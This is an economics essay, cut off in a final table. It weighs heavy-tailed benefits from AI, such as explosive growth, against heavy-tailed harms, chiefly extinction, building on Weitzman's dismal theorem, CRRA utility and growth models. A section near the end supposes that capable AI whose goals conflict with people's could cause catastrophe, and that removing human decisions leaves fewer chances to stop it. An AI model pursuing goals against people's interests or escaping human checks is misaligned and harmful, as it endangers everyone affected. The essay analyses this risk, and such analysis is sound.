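# Extreme benefits and extreme harms from AI: the economics of two heavy tails

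## Heavy tails, expected utility and the climate argument

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring very large benefits and very large harms. Economists have modelled benefits such as economic growth many times faster than today's and much longer lives. The gravest harm is human extinction. Anyone deciding how quickly to develop AI, or how much to spend on making it safe, has to weigh outcomes that are far outside ordinary experience and whose probabilities nobody knows well.

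Economists have studied a one-sided version of this problem in climate change, which has no extreme good outcome to set against the possible catastrophe. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used a mathematical result he called the dismal theorem to argue that a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. AI may have an extreme good outcome, and how much this offsets the risk of catastrophe depends largely on whether there is a limit to the welfare that people can gain from extra consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI takeover, finds that at realistic levels of risk aversion it is worth paying to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and that only welfare without an upper limit can overturn this result.

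### Heavy tails

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values of an uncertain quantity, and its tails cover the extreme values at either end. A tail is heavy when its probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails because its probabilities fall faster than exponentially. A power-law or Pareto distribution has a heavy tail. The chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α) for some fixed α, so doubling x divides the chance by the same number however large x is.

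The difference is slight near the middle of the curves but becomes very large further out. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted both kinds of curve to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He gave both a median of 3°C and a 15 percent chance of reaching 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Power law | Normal |
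|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.5°C | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 6°C | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10°C | 0.014 | 0.0000007 |
| 12°C | 0.008 | 0.0000000003 |

At 6°C the power law gives three times the normal probability; at 10°C it gives about 20,000 times as much.

Records offer a rough test of whether a tail is thin or heavy. In thin-tailed data, a new record is usually close to the old one. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) illustrates this with Hurricane Patricia, the most intense on record, which beat the previous lowest central pressure by 1.1 percent. In heavy-tailed data, such as hurricane damage, the worst case so far is a poor guide to the next one. Katrina's damage exceeds that of the next most damaging storm since 1980 by 10 percent, and that storm's damage exceeds the third's by 44 percent.

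A power law has infinite variance when α is 2 or less, and its mean is also infinite when α is 1 or less. But the lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed, has a finite mean and variance even though its upper tail is heavy by Weitzman's definition.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

Economists usually rank risky choices by expected utility. They multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Utility here measures how much good a level of consumption does, and each further unit of consumption adds less of it. The standard formula has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

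U(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1−γ), with U(C) = ln C when γ = 1.

The parameter γ sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption C rises. Marginal utility, the gain from one small extra unit, equals C^(−γ). With γ = 2, which Weitzman regards as plausible, a person whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its former level gains 100 times as much from an extra unit as before. Anyone with γ = 2 would also refuse a coin toss between halving and doubling their consumption. The average outcome is 1.25 times present consumption, but the toss has the same expected utility as receiving 0.8 times present consumption for certain.

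Whether CRRA utility has a ceiling depends on γ. Above 1, the exponent 1−γ is negative, so C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, and utility climbs towards a limit that it never passes. Below 1, the exponent is positive and utility grows for ever. The logarithm also grows for ever, though very slowly. The curves are easier to compare after a shift that sets the utility of present consumption, C = 1, at zero:

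U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ).

For γ greater than 1 the ceiling is then 1/(γ−1).

| Consumption (present = 1) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | −2 | no floor | no floor | no floor |
| 0.01 | −1.8 | −4.6 | −99 | −4,999.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.495 |
| 100 | 18 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.49995 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998 | 13.8 | 0.999999 | just under 0.5 |
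| Without limit | no ceiling | no ceiling | 1 | 0.5 |

With γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption achieves nine tenths of all the gain that consumption could ever bring. Losses are another matter. A fall to one hundredth of present consumption costs 99 units, against a possible gain of 1. For γ below 1 the position is reversed, with a limit to the losses and none to the gains. No value of γ gives CRRA utility both a ceiling and a floor, and at γ = 1 it has neither. (Whether human welfare really has a ceiling is a further question, which the choice of a convenient formula cannot settle.)

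### The value of life and the zero point

Economists bring death into the calculation by looking at how people trade money against small risks of dying. Suppose each of 10,000 people would give up 1 percent of a year's consumption to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay 100 years of one person's consumption to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life, and Weitzman takes a figure of roughly 100 times annual consumption per head from the empirical literature. If a person has 40 years left to live and future years are not discounted, each year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption.

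The value of a life-year also has an exact expression, U(C) / (C × U′(C)), where U′ is marginal utility. The formula makes sense only with utility measured from death. Choices between levels of consumption do not depend on where the zero of utility lies, which is why the shift in the table was harmless. Choices that involve dying depend on how far ordinary life stands above death, and economists usually put the zero at death to make that distance explicit. They then add a constant, v, to the utility of the living:

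U(C) = v + (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ).

At the present level of consumption, a year of life is worth v years of consumption. Setting the utility of death to zero is a measurement convention, but v has to match what people will pay to stay alive.

Extinction is usually treated the same way, with zero welfare in every later year. The loss is then all the welfare that would otherwise have existed, including that of people not yet born. Counting those people's welfare is an ethical assumption, and it conflicts with the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose.

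### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1. Future consumption, C, is what remains after all damage from climate change, and Y = ln C is its logarithm, so that Y = 0 means no change and Y = −4.6 means a fall to one hundredth. Weitzman asks how much present consumption society would give up for one extra unit of future consumption, delivered with certainty. The answer compares marginal utility then with marginal utility now:

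E[M] = β × E[C^(−γ)] = β × E[exp(−γY)],

where E stands for an expected value and β is a discount factor for the passage of time.

Suppose that Y follows a normal distribution whose mean μ and spread s, its standard deviation, are known. The price is then finite:

E[M] = β × exp(−γμ + ½γ²s²).

Economists routinely use this formula in finance and cost-benefit analysis, but nobody knows s for climate change. Weitzman supposes that people estimate it from n observations, which he likens to the findings of n scientific and economic studies. Their prior distribution, which describes their beliefs before they see the evidence, is proportional to s^(−k). He chose this form because it favours no particular unit of measurement.

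Evidence narrows the plausible range of the spread s but never rules out very large values, whose probability still falls only as a power of s. Averaging the normal curve over all possible values of s gives a Student-t distribution. This looks much like a bell curve with a slightly flatter centre, but both its tails are power laws, with a density that falls as |Y|^(−(n+k)).

As Y falls in the lower tail, marginal utility exp(−γY) grows exponentially while the density shrinks only as a power, so expected marginal utility is infinite for every γ above zero. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the expectation finite. According to Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Michael Schwarz derived the power-law tail in 1999 and John Geweke pointed out the infinite expectation in 2001. Weitzman combined the two results and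 worked out what they meant for climate policy.

With n + k = 50 and γ = 2, the infinity comes from consumption levels too low for anyone to survive. The product of density and marginal utility keeps shrinking through the tail until Y reaches about −25, where consumption is one seventy-billionth of today's. The product rises without limit only below that point.

### A floor on consumption

Weitzman accordingly closed the model with a floor, D, the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. He tied D to a parameter λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. It is modelled on the value of a statistical life, but stands for something like the value of civilisation. For γ greater than 1,

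D = [1 + (γ−1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1)).

With γ = 2, a λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1 percent of present consumption, and a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1 percent. The floor makes the expectation finite because marginal utility cannot exceed D^(−γ). The exact form of the dismal theorem is that E[M] grows without limit as λ does, for any n and k.

Weitzman thought the problem remained even with the infinity removed, and the calculation supports this view. The cap on marginal utility is about 10,000 when λ is 100 and about 1,000,000 when λ is 1,000. A one-in-a-million chance of ending up at the floor therefore adds 0.01 to the price of future consumption when λ is 100 and 1 when λ is 1,000, before discounting. No market or survey provides the right value of λ for a whole civilisation.

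His best-known illustration assumes λ = 1,000, γ = 2 and a 0.005 probability that a catastrophe ends all life. With the utility of death set at zero, utility is then 1,001 − 1/C, which is 1,000 at present consumption (C = 1). The risk lowers expected utility to 995. To remove it, society would give up consumption until utility without the risk also fell to 995. This happens at C = 1/6, a loss of 83 percent of consumption.

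This calculation does not need a heavy tail, because it assumes a single catastrophe with a stated probability, p. With γ = 2, the share society would pay is pλ/(1 + pλ), which drops to 33 percent at λ = 100. The example therefore shows the effect of placing a very high value on civilisation. A heavy tail matters when estimating how likely the catastrophe is and how large the losses could be.

The floor also affects which values of γ are plausible. In the manuscript of the same paper, Weitzman (2008) wrote that values of life as large as those economists observe are essentially compatible only with γ above 1. With γ = 0.5, for instance, his formula limits λ to at most 2. That inference assumes that some positive level of consumption is as bad as death. Without this assumption, γ = 0.5 is compatible with any value of life if the constant v is large enough, but life with almost nothing to consume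 is then still better than death. The assumption matters because CRRA utility has a ceiling only when γ is above 1.

### Objections to the theorem

Critics have asked where the prior on s comes from. Millner notes that the principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of expressing ignorance, gives s an exponential prior, which removes the power-law tail. But if Y is normal for any given s, the expectation is still infinite, because the price for a given spread contains the factor exp(½γ²s²), which eventually outgrows any exponential decline. The expectation is finite only if the probability of large spreads falls at least about as fast as exp(−½γ²s²) or if s has a known upper limit, and justifying either assumption requires firm knowledge of extremes.

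A more damaging objection, raised by Larry Karp and separately by John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, is that the infinite price applies only to the first guaranteed unit of consumption sent into the future. Once society has sent a definite amount, future consumption cannot fall below that amount, so marginal utility becomes finite. The best transfer is then an ordinary fraction of present consumption. Conte and Kelly report that in Karp's analysis this fraction is never more than half.

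Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can make such a transfer. Cutting emissions changes the odds of catastrophe but doesn't guarantee any consumption to those who live through one. In his extension of the model, policy thins the tail of future temperatures, and the result depends on how much it does so. Under a common assumption about climate damage and a temperature density that falls as the inverse square of temperature, expected welfare is finite only if γ is below 1.5. This restores much of Weitzman's conclusion, but only if utility has no lower bound as consumption approaches zero.

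Numerical work suggests that the floor on consumption matters most when it is very low. Conte and Kelly describe a model by Stephen Newbold and Adam Daigneault in which society should pay 10 percent of consumption a year to eliminate all warming if consumption cannot fall below 0.5 percent of its current level. If the floor is one ten-millionth of the current level, society should pay 99 percent. Weitzman also held that uncertainty about catastrophe could matter more than the discount rate, which climate economists had long argued about. Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, put heavy-tailed distributions into a climate-economy model and found that welfare depended strongly on the tails, but that the rate of time preference could still matter under plausible assumptions.

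### Other catastrophes

Weitzman's list of worst cases comparable to climate change included biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He judged climate change the most pressing, but conceded that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". In support, he argued that genetically modified crops were less worrying because countless mutations have already been through natural selection. The odds of an asteroid impact can be estimated well from past collisions and known orbits, and he put the chance of a climate cataclysm within two centuries at roughly 10,000 times that of a very large impact.

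He offered no separate argument about computers. His test was how much experience and prior knowledge limit the probability of the worst outcomes, and by that test an unprecedented technology is more like climate change than like asteroids.

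## Why the benefits of AI might have a heavy upper tail

Weitzman could leave the benefits of emissions out of his argument because they are limited. Burning fossil fuels gives people cheap energy, and they gain at most what it would cost them to do without it. If ending emissions cost a tenth of output, for example, a society that kept emitting would be about 11 percent richer than one that stopped. The true cost may be higher or lower, but it is still only a share of output. Uncertainty about climate change therefore makes the lower tail of future consumption heavier but barely changes the upper tail.

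The gains from AI have no obvious limit of this kind, because AI could change how fast the economy grows. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. It uses growth of 10 percent a year as an illustration, compared with about 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years, and also considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite in finite time. Either case could have a large effect on the average outcome even if it is unlikely.

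### Compounding

Growth at a continuous rate g for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT). Because g is in the exponent, a modest range of growth rates produces an enormous range of consumption levels. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90 percent chance that growth over the next 50 years will be 2 percent a year, a 9 percent chance that it will be 10 percent and a 1 percent chance that it will be 30 percent.

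| Growth rate | Probability | Consumption after 50 years (present = 1) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 148 | 13 |
| 30% | 0.01 | 3,269,017 | 32,690 |

Average consumption is about 32,700 times today's, and more than 99.9 percent of that average comes from the least likely case. Growth at the average rate of 3 percent would multiply consumption by only 4.5.

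Growth in the unlikely case has to be very fast to have this effect. A 1 percent chance of rapid growth adds as much to average consumption as a 99 percent chance of ordinary growth only if the rapid growth stays above about 11 percent a year for the full 50 years. At 7 percent, consumption rises 33-fold, and a 1 percent chance of that adds only 0.33 times initial consumption to the average.

Consumption can have a heavy tail even if the growth rate does not. If the long-run growth rate is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, consumption is lognormal. After T years, its median is e^(mT) times today's level, and its mean is exp(mT + ½s²T²) times today's level. With m and s both at 2 percent, the mean after 50 years is 4.5 and the median is 2.7. After 200 years, the mean is about 163,000 and the median is 55. The gap grows so quickly because the uncertainty is about a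 permanent growth rate, whereas good and bad years that cancelled each other out would widen it far less.

A slightly thicker tail for growth gives a power law for consumption. Suppose the chance that growth exceeds g falls as exp(−g/b). The chance that consumption exceeds x is then x^(−1/(bT)), which is a power law with α = 1/(bT). If b is 2 percent, consumption has an infinite variance from year 25 and an infinite mean from year 50. (What such consumption would be worth to people is a separate matter, since CRRA utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1.)

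### Feedback

In many growth models, rising living standards depend on new ideas, and new ideas depend on the number of researchers. Jones notes that in one such model, 10 percent growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it has. The human population cannot supply that many researchers, but AI might. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares improvements in AI efficiency to population growth, because they let a given stock of computers run more automated researchers.

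A small model shows what this could do. Let A be the level of technology, starting at 1, and let output be proportional to it. Suppose that R researchers improve technology at a rate of 2 percent a year times R:

dA/dt = 0.02 × R × A.

With R fixed at 1, technology and output grow by 2 percent a year for ever. Now suppose that AI does the research, and that society pays for AI researchers in proportion to its output, so that R = A. The equation becomes

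dA/dt = 0.02A².

Dividing both sides by A² shows that 1/A falls by 0.02 every year. It starts at 1, so

1/A = 1 − 0.02t, and A = 1/(1 − 0.02t).

The denominator reaches zero in year 50, when A becomes infinite. The growth rate at any moment is 0.02A, so each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and the infinite series adds up to 50 years. Output is still only 5 times its starting level in year 40, when growth is 10 percent a year, but it is 10 times its starting level in year 45 and 50 times in year 49.

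Physics rules out the last part of this path. Production takes energy and matter, and since nothing travels faster than light, people and machines can reach only a finite amount of either in a finite time. *The Economics of p(doom)* states that a literal singularity is impossible but that growth could still accelerate strongly. The real economy would have to leave the curve before year 50, but the equation does not determine when.

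The result also depends on the exponent. Replacing A² with A^p gives the following paths, all of which begin with growth of 2 percent.

| Exponent p | Output in year 25 | Output in year 50 | Year of singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | never |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | infinite | 50 |

Below 1, growth slows down even though AI does the research. Above 1, it speeds up until something outside the model intervenes.

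Very fast growth is possible without feedback through research. Adding machines to a fixed number of workers normally brings smaller and smaller gains, because the machines need people to work with them. If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, machines could keep building machines without needing more workers. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, growth then rises towards the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, which has historically been 20 to 30 percent a year. Such growth would be explosive, at about ten or more times the historical rate of economic growth, but would not involve a singularity.

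### Bottleneck tasks

Many economists doubt that growth could accelerate so much, because production combines many tasks and the slowest holds back the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors in their desktop computers as they had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which ones to invert.

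Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this idea into a model. Total output Y combines the outputs of separate tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest one. If AI makes tasks that account for a share s of costs infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

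(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in their simulations. The table shows the results of their formula for software (about 2 percent of US output), cognitive work (a third, by their estimate), and nearly everything.

| Share automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in 95 percent of the economy would raise output less than fourfold. The figures are somewhat too low as forecasts because they hold the output of the remaining tasks fixed, although displaced workers could move into those tasks. They are also very sensitive to σ.

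Jones and Tonetti then simulated growth over time, allowing automation to speed up research as well as production. In the version fitted to data on US private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In a second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

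In the slower version, the growth rate eventually approaches Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly past growth feeds future growth. With n at 1 percent and the paper's estimate of 0.95 for Φ, that is 19 percent a year. If Φ were 0.9, the rate would be 9 percent, and if Φ were 1 or more, growth would accelerate without limit. Uncertainty about whether Φ is slightly above or below 1 therefore produces a heavy upper tail for long-run growth, although the economy would take a very long time to approach its long-run rate.

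Critics of the bottleneck argument mostly dispute its timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to the weight economists give these bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than they allow. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives an economic reason to expect earlier automation. Competition gives everyone a motive to remove the remaining human tasks, because a firm that keeps slow human decisions in its processes loses ground to one that does not.

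That motive will not remove every such task. Jones and Tonetti mention calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. In some of these jobs, customers may want a person even if a machine could do the work. If such tasks are essential and nothing can replace them, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year. The upper tail of measured output is heavy only if there is a real chance that growth will not slow in this way.

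### Energy and hardware

*The Economics of p(doom)* lists power supply, the electric grid, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation among the things that could slow AI down. It argues that investment can overcome some of these constraints and that AI may itself bring advances such as fusion power. Its model assumes that energy and other hardware keep pace with computing, which is convenient for studying welfare but is not evidence that they would.

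The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly 10,000 times as much power as people now use. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 30 percent a year would require all of that power within about 31 years. Growth could continue after that only if each unit of output needed much less energy or if industry moved into space.

A physical ceiling of this sort makes the average finite, but the upper tail may still account for most of it. If output stopped growing at 10,000 times its present level, a 1 percent chance of reaching that level would add 100 times present output to the average, compared with 2.7 times from ordinary growth. A 1 percent chance of reaching the ceiling would contribute less than ordinary growth only if the ceiling were below about 270 times present output.

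### Diminishing returns to research

The feedback model assumed that discoveries don't become harder to make as technology advances, but in most industries they do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues review the evidence for this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and ask whether AI research could be different. They measure the feedback by how much a 1 percent rise in the level of technology increases the pace of further discovery, with the number of researchers held fixed. The pace has to increase by more than 1 percent for growth to accelerate by itself. The increase has been well below 1 percent in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

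AI adds a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Both loops count towards the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that reaching it requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they put the actual rise at about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. By this estimate, AI progress could not yet sustain its own acceleration without more computing power or more human researchers.

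But the figure has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. Their calculation also leaves out a slower loop in which AI raises revenue, revenue buys more computers and the computers improve AI. Other limits work against acceleration, including the need for experiments that better algorithms cannot replace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that automated research could sustain successive speed-ups, but acknowledges that shortages of training data and of computing power for experiments might slow it.

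Even a strong feedback loop within AI research may not extend to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise economic output. Progress could accelerate where answers are easy to check, as in much of mathematics and programming, but remain slow elsewhere. It could also come in spurts, with AI rapidly improving one part of the training process until another part, which it cannot improve, limits further progress.

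### Looking for early signs

In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus proposed testing for an approaching singularity with ordinary economic data. If machines were about to make labour unnecessary, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

The tests are better at ruling out a singularity in the next few years than one in 50 years. In the equation dA/dt = 0.02A², growth is still only 4 percent halfway to the singularity. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the paths with complete and incomplete automation look the same for the next 75 years and then diverge sharply. In their data, the share of US business income going to capital rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. A rising capital share is one of the signs to look for, but it could have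 other causes.

### Growth forecasts

The broadest recent survey found little expectation of explosive growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast US growth overall, and then assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and completes years of research in months or days. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14 percent.

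| Group | Overall median, 2045–2049 | Median with rapid progress | 10th to 90th percentile with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists who expected capable AI but modest growth most often cited slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Even so, their growth forecasts are higher than most official ones, which cluster around 2 percent for the late 2020s.

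These figures are good evidence about the centre of the distribution, but the average level of future consumption depends on the extremes. All the percentiles in the table are below 11 percent, the growth rate at which a 1 percent chance would contribute as much to that average as ordinary growth. The survey is less informative above that rate, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts, and some experts had forecast much faster growth. A forecaster could agree with every median in the table and still think the upper tail is heavy.

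Economists' calculations vary even more. Karger and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.5 to 1.3 points. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, both estimates use the same formula and differ only in their inputs. At the other extreme, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give explosive growth by 2100 roughly even odds if AI can substitute broadly for human labour. Their view contradicts Acemoglu's less than it seems to, because his estimate covers the AI adoption he considers realistic in the near term.

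### Productivity and AI's achievements

American productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, a healthy but unremarkable pace (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The annualised rate for that quarter alone was 3.6 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but a single quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mainly to causes that began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

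Spending on AI has also affected the economy by adding to demand. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 percent. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Including the associated rise in share prices brings it to 0.6 percent. This demand would exist even if the data centres produced nothing useful. Furman also sees signs of higher productivity from AI, but calls them debatable and "not large".

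AI's intellectual achievements are much more striking. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, and in some tests they diagnosed difficult illnesses more accurately than doctors. These results show that AI can do original work at the highest level, and they make automated research more plausible. They are much weaker evidence about growth. Mathematical research is a tiny part of the economy, so by Jones and Tonetti's formula even unlimited amounts of it would add little to output directly. A better diagnosis still needs a treatment, and a new treatment needs trials, factories and nurses. If people live longer as a result, much of the benefit will not be counted in output.

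More theorems may do little to settle the argument about growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. The most important evidence would be a fall in the number of tasks that need people, in laboratories and hospitals as well as in software, followed by faster growth in total output.

### Why the two tails go together

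The same developments that could make growth explosive could also make AI dangerous. Jones argues that the future in which AI greatly raises living standards is also the one in which it seems most likely to threaten human existence. An AI that can run research programmes without help could also do great harm if its goals conflicted with people's. Removing human decisions from production speeds up growth, but it also leaves fewer chances to notice and stop something going wrong. Some of the economists in Karger's survey listed existential risk among the things that might hold back growth after rapid AI progress.

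However, some of the extreme harms could arrive before the extreme benefits, or without them. In his 2026 essay, Jones observes that bottlenecks delay growth because nearly all of them must be removed before output can rise sharply, whereas someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one part of the system. An AI that was superhuman only at programming would not transform the economy, but it could help an attacker disrupt the financial system or a virology laboratory.

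Because the extinction risk is correlated with the benefits, the largest benefits should be weighed against the risk of extinction given that AI is powerful enough to produce them. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of becoming powerful enough to transform living standards, and that it would then have a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. If weaker AI carries no such risk, the overall probability of extinction is 1 percent, but it is 10 percent in the futures where AI could transform living standards.

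## What happens to expected value when both tails are heavy

Weitzman's model of climate change already has a heavy upper tail. The logarithm of future consumption, Y = ln C, follows a Student-t distribution, which is symmetric about its mean. If the mean is zero, people two centuries from now are as likely to be a million times richer than today as a million times poorer. The good half of the distribution does not affect the dismal theorem, because the theorem is about the value of one extra unit of consumption, which is almost nothing to people who are very rich. Comparing AI's benefits with its dangers requires a measure that counts both halves.

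### How the upper tail drops out

The upper tail in this model is heavier than a power law. To divide the chance of exceeding a level of consumption by a fixed number, that level must be squared, rather than doubled as under a power law. Expected future consumption is infinite no matter how many studies people can learn from. Weitzman had no reason to expect a warmer climate to make people so rich. The heavy upper tail is a by-product of the symmetric normal curve he started with.

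Extreme gains cause no problem in this calculation because the price of a sure future unit is proportional to the expected value of C^(−γ). With γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption contributes 0.01 times its probability to that average, and a millionfold rise contributes 0.000000000001 times its probability. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the tenfold rise to the millionfold rise lowers the average by about 0.001, whereas moving them to a fall to a thousandth of present consumption raises it by about 100,000.

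Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, define heavy left and right tails separately. They prove that a heavy left tail makes the price infinite if relative risk aversion always stays above some positive number. Their condition places no restriction on the right tail.

### Pricing a unit and choosing between gambles

A sure unit adds a little to consumption in every possible future. Because the addition is small, its value depends only on the slope of the utility curve at each outcome, and the curve is steep only where consumption is low.

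A decision to develop AI changes the probabilities of whole outcomes, so comparing futures with and without AI requires the utility of each outcome (the height of the utility curve). Utility can keep rising long after marginal utility (the slope) has become negligible. The two measures can even lead to opposite conclusions, as in this example with γ = 0.5.

| Future consumption | Price of a sure unit, before discounting | Expected utility (present = 0) |
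|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 0 |
| Equal chances of 0.25 and 9 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| Equal chances of 0.25 and 1,000,000 | 1.0005 | 998.5 |

The first gamble makes a sure unit more valuable, even though the gamble is better overall than keeping present consumption. A high price means that insurance against the bad outcome is worth a lot. Replacing 9 with 1,000,000 hardly changes the price but multiplies expected utility by more than 600.

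Weitzman wrote that other indicators, such as society's willingness to pay to avoid the uncertainty altogether, give results similar to those from the one he used. That is true when γ is above 1, the range he thought realistic, but not when γ is 1 or below.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the usual version of the theorem "actually contains no policy decisions". When he adds a policy to the model, a tail that dominates expected welfare need not dominate the choice of policy. For example, if no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they would reduce expected welfare by the same amount under every policy and cancel out of the comparison. The upper tail could also cancel out if extreme wealth were equally likely with and without the policy.

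AI policy is unlikely to allow such a cancellation, because slowing AI down or making it safer would change the chances of both extremes. Millner's extension of the dismal theorem has the right form for this case. If q(C; a) is the density of future consumption when society spends a on policy, the benefit of spending slightly more is proportional to

∫ U(C) × ∂q(C; a)/∂a dC.

The formula multiplies utility itself by the change in probability. Millner uses it to study the lower tail of consumption, but very good outcomes enter it the same way as very bad ones.

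### Expected utility in the same model

Expected utility follows from the CRRA formula once consumption is written as C = exp(Y):

E[U] = E[exp((1−γ)Y)] / (1−γ) when γ ≠ 1, and E[U] = E[Y] when γ = 1.

Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, explain that the problem depends on the expectation in the numerator. This expectation is infinite for every γ except 1 because, as with marginal utility, the exponential grows faster than the density shrinks in one of the tails.

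Whether expected utility is plus or minus infinity depends on which tail makes the numerator infinite. When γ is above 1, the lower tail does, because (1−γ)Y is large and positive when consumption is very low. Dividing by the negative number 1−γ then gives an expected utility of minus infinity. When γ is below 1, the upper tail makes the numerator infinite, the divisor is positive, and expected utility is plus infinity. At γ = 1, expected utility is the mean of Y, which exists if n + k is greater than 2.

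John Geweke published the underlying result in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), and Weitzman credits him with the example. In Nordhaus's summary, expected utility is minus infinity whenever γ differs from 1. This is right for γ above 1, which he assumes throughout, but for γ below 1 expected utility is plus infinity.

Both infinities come from levels of consumption that no one could experience. For n + k = 50, the last column of the table shows where the product of density and utility stops shrinking and starts to grow without limit.

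| γ | Expected utility | Consumption at which the product starts to grow (present = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +∞ | above 5 × 10²¹ |
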